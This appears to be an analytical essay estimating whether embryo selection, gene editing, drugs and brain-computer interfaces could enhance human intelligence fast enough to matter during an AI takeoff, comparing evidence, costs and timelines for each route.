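Karavani and colleagues used a genetic score that explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ among a group of young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated ten children for each pair and picked the child with the highest score. A typical round of IVF yields about five usable embryos, so the realistic gain from choosing among embryos at the time was 2.5 IQ points.

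Nucleus has a better score, which it tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. It advertises a gain of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo gain half of that, or 7 points. A geneticist's critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a gain of at most about 6 points from ten embryos and notes that one person's scores can differ by 8 points when they take an IQ test twice. The company and its critic therefore nearly agree on the size of the gain and disagree mainly about whether it is worth paying for. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* puts the price at roughly $10,000.

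The gain is also an average, and Nucleus's own figures imply that the chosen child would score higher than an unselected sibling only about seven times in ten. In September the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says doctors should not yet use this kind of screening.

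All of these estimates assume that the best embryo becomes a baby. Often it does not survive freezing or fails to implant, and the parents have to use the second or third best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses with data from IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, the losses reduced the expected gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

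### Waiting for the children to grow up

A couple who choose an embryo this month will have a baby in about September 2027. The child could start research around 2049 after a first degree, or in the 2050s after a doctorate. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, at about the time the child is born.

Better AI could improve the scores, but children would still take as long to grow up, and the next round of selection has to wait until they have children of their own. A participant in *SRG 4*, another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rewrote Good's argument with "ultraintelligent person" in place of "ultraintelligent machine". The logic is the same, but each generation takes about 25 years. At that pace, the 49 steps of 10% in Chalmers's argument would take more than 1,200 years.

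### Many generations in a dish

Laboratories could avoid part of this delay if they learned to make human eggs and sperm from ordinary cells. The simplest use would be to give each couple hundreds of eggs instead of about ten. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing among that many embryos could add 15 to 30 IQ points, although each extra embryo costs money to test and adds less than the one before.

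A more ambitious use is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its present form in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Only the embryos from the last round would go to parents. A dozen rounds might take about a year, compared with three centuries for a dozen human generations.

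The last two rows of Shulman and Bostrom's table give upper limits for this procedure. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation available to the next. An IQ of 200 is also far beyond what any test can measure. Geneticists estimate the effect of each variant in people within the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in someone with thousands of favourable variants.

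The main technical obstacle to iterated embryo selection is producing eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an entry on an effective altruism forum. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed in the late 2010s that the procedure was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. That would be too expensive to repeat for each couple, so the children might be unrelated to the people who raised them. Human cloning is a reason for caution, since many people expected it soon after the first mammals were cloned, but as far as anyone knows it has never happened.

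Even if enhancement fully succeeded, the enhanced people would still have ordinary limits on their time. One participant in *SRG 4* points out that someone far more gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann could perhaps master any field but would not live long enough to master them all. An AI company can assign a separate copy of its model to each field.

### Editing genes

Gene editing would change variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies edited as embryos. But that experiment targeted a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, each with some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

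Geneticists also often do not know which variants to edit. A variant can predict higher scores merely because people tend to inherit it with another variant that raises them. This hardly matters for selection, since an embryo with the first variant usually has the second as well, but editing only the first would not raise scores.

Editing adults' genes is the only genetic route that doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, so it would be the most useful one in a short takeoff. It is also the least developed, and nobody has shown that it can raise an adult's intelligence. The editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons and make many changes in each. Some of the genetic variants that affect intelligence probably act mainly while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might do little.

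### Drugs and diet

Drugs would be faster than any genetic method, because a person can take one today, but the evidence for large effects is poor. Bostrom did not expect much from them. The most optimistic remark in *SRG 4* comes from the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. Iodine appears to add 3 or 4 points in people who lack it, but most people in rich countries already get enough. Either gain would be a one-time increase.

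Small effects can still add up across many people. Bostrom calculated that a safe, cheap drug that improved the mental performance of ten million scientists by just 1% would help science about as much as 100,000 additional scientists. But that 1% gain is tiny compared with the one in Forethought's forecast of a software explosion, in which AI multiplies a company's research labour 900-fold on the first day.

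### How an implant reads and writes

A neuron signals by firing a voltage pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second, which a nearby electrode can detect. In most current trials, surgeons place electrodes in the area of the brain that controls the hand, and the patient tries to move the hand or imagines moving it. Software learns which patterns of firing go with which intended movements, then moves a cursor to match. Implants that decode speech work in a similar way but record from the area that controls the lips, tongue and voice box.

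To write to the brain, an electrode releases a small current that makes the neurons around it fire, and the person sees or feels something. This is much cruder than reading from the brain, because the current affects every neuron nearby, while normal sight depends on precise patterns across millions of them. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics describes a visual implant that can produce 100 tiny flashes of light. He agrees that a spoken description of the scene is probably more useful to a blind person for now.

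Brain-computer interfaces have quickly become better at reading brain signals. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French collection of Neuralink's published results, reports that able-bodied people transmit 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse and that several Neuralink users have reached this range. One exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week. The table compares these figures with results for text and speech.

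| Method | Speed |
|---|---|
| Mouse, able-bodied user | 8 to 10 bits a second |
| Neuralink cursor, best users | 10 bits a second or slightly more |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | up to 40 words a minute |
| Speech implant, Stanford University, 2023 | 62 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |
| Speech implant, University of California, Davis, 2024 | about 32 words a minute, 97% of them right |
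| Ordinary conversation | about 150 words a minute, or 40 bits a second |

These speeds are life-changing for someone who can't move or speak. They are close to the speeds healthy people reach with their hands and voices, but so far no faster.

### Human trials in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and success would not automatically bring approval to sell the device. Neuralink's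 *Clinical Trials* lists a speech trial as active and one for restoring sight as upcoming.

Other companies want to avoid opening the skull. Synchron passes a mesh of electrodes through a blood vessel until it lies next to the part of the brain that controls movement. This makes the operation safer, but the electrodes are further from the neurons and pick up a blurrier signal. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes. The company launched in January 2026 and described this as long-term research, with no device ready for patients.

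Some improvements to implants come from software and need no further surgery. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company adapted a decoding model trained on one participant for use with another, changing only 1% of it. The adapted model worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. This favours implants on the third test, because users could get upgrades as often as the company trains better models. Adding electrodes, however, would usually require another operation.

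All these trials aim to restore abilities that patients have lost. None of them tests whether an implant makes a healthy person think better.

### The argument for merging with AI

Musk has long presented Neuralink as a way for people to avoid being left behind by AI. In his view, people are already partly merged with their phones and computers, but the connection is slow, especially for output, which has to pass through a few fingers or the voice. He argues that a much faster connection would let AI work as another layer of a person's mind. Altman made a similar case in a 2017 essay, calling a merger with AI probably the best outcome people could hope for.

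Unlike genetic enhancement, a successful merger with AI would improve people every time AI improved, and any advance that helped machines would help people equally. Chess offered some support for this idea. For several years after computers had overtaken the world champion, a person working with a chess program could beat the best programs playing alone. But this advantage lasted only as long as people saw things that the programs missed. Today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

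Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that sending more data into the brain would not make anyone think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain could handle it. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large area of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. To make use of more data, engineers would have to upgrade most of the brain, which would amount to building an AI inside the skull. An ordinary computer can provide nearly everything else a healthy person might want from an implant, such as perfect recall of documents or fast arithmetic.

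Surgery also carries risks that a healthy person has little reason to accept. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Neuralink says it has had no serious device-related problems, although the electrode threads of its first patient partly pulled out of the brain.

### Ten bits a second

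Bostrom's figure for the eye measures information entering the brain, so supporters of merging can reply that the bottleneck is output. The most direct evidence against that reply is the 2025 article *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people handle per second in tasks ranging from typing to memory contests, and found about 10 bits a second in nearly all of them.

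*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the result of a task. For typing, it counts which key is pressed but not how hard. A typist working at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

People do not do far better at tasks that involve little movement, such as recognising objects or memorising cards, than at tasks that depend on their fingers, so the limit on their speed appears to be in the brain. Neuralink's best cursor users may therefore already be close to that limit, and an implant with a hundred times as many electrodes would mostly be idle while its user decided what to do.

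Angle, who builds implants, replied to Zheng and Meister in a published essay. He puts speech at about 40 bits a second, four times their typical figure, but this hardly changes the argument. He also points out that reading 10 bits a second from a brain can require recording far more data. An implant needs detailed recordings to find a simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture of a whole car to read the few characters on its number plate.

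His main objection is that people want more from their senses and bodies than the ability to complete tasks. For example, being told that a robot has hit a golf ball is not much like playing golf. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it does not support the merger argument. Angle accepts that if the estimate is right, a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person decides to do.

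The estimate measures the decisions that come out of the brain rather than the thinking behind them, a gap that Angle's reply leaves open. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 600 seconds, yet may have thought hard the whole time. An implant that improved the thinking might lead to a better move without raising the bit rate. Zheng and Meister have shown that a faster connection, which is what the companies are building, is unlikely to make people smarter, but they have not ruled out that other kinds of implants could.

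A perfect brain-computer interface would still help a little. If someone who supervises AI systems spends a fifth of the day typing and speaking and the rest reading and thinking, eliminating the typing and speaking would make them 1.25 times as productive. But they would still have to take the time to understand what much faster AI systems had worked out.

### How long a takeoff would have to last

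These estimates are rough judgements of when each route could first add people or abilities that matter, if work on it began when the takeoff did. None of them is a point at which people would match AI.

| Route | What people have to wait for | Takeoff length at which it begins to count |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and better diet | Little, but the gains are very small | Months |
| Brain-computer interfaces for healthy people | Trials in patients, approval, then evidence of better thinking | About 10 years, if such evidence ever appears |
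| Gene editing in adults | A way to edit most of the brain safely, then trials | 10 to 20 years, if it works at all |
| Embryo selection | The children's education | About 25 years |
| Iterated embryo selection | Lab-made eggs and sperm, then the children's education | About 35 years, or 25 if AI greatly speeds up the laboratory work |

AI could shorten most of the waits in the second column, but every method that starts with an embryo would still take at least 20 years or so, because the child has to grow up. The software explosions in Forethought's forecast would end long before then. Embryo selection would start to matter only in the longest takeoffs, such as one that had to wait for several rounds of new chip factories and power stations.

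Even a very slow takeoff would leave the selected children behind. If AI's capability doubled only every ten years, it would be nearly six times as capable after 25 years, while the children would have about 7 extra IQ points.

### Wiser people before the takeoff

Some people also hope that enhanced humans could make AI safe before a takeoff begins, so that nobody would need to keep up with it. When Shulman and Bostrom's paper first appeared as a preprint, MIRI's *New Paper* drew attention to what iterated selection might mean for the effort to build friendly AI. A participant in *SRG 4* suggested that greatly enhanced people might solve the problems that threaten human survival, provided humanity survived until they grew up. Another participant replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

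Small average gains matter more here than they do in a race with machines, because they greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 7 points, the proportion would rise to about 1 in 180, roughly four times as many. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than a tenth of American parents would ever go through IVF for this. If a tenth did, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about a third. A score built from reasoning tests also doesn't measure whether a person is wise or honest.

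Timing is again the larger problem. The AI Futures Project's plan, which includes one of the longest delays under discussion, would postpone superintelligence until 2040, when a child selected today would turn 13. A pause would have to last until about 2050 for that child to be old enough to help.

If IQ scores follow a bell curve across the world, about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145. Very few of them work on AI safety, and hiring a few thousand more would take months.
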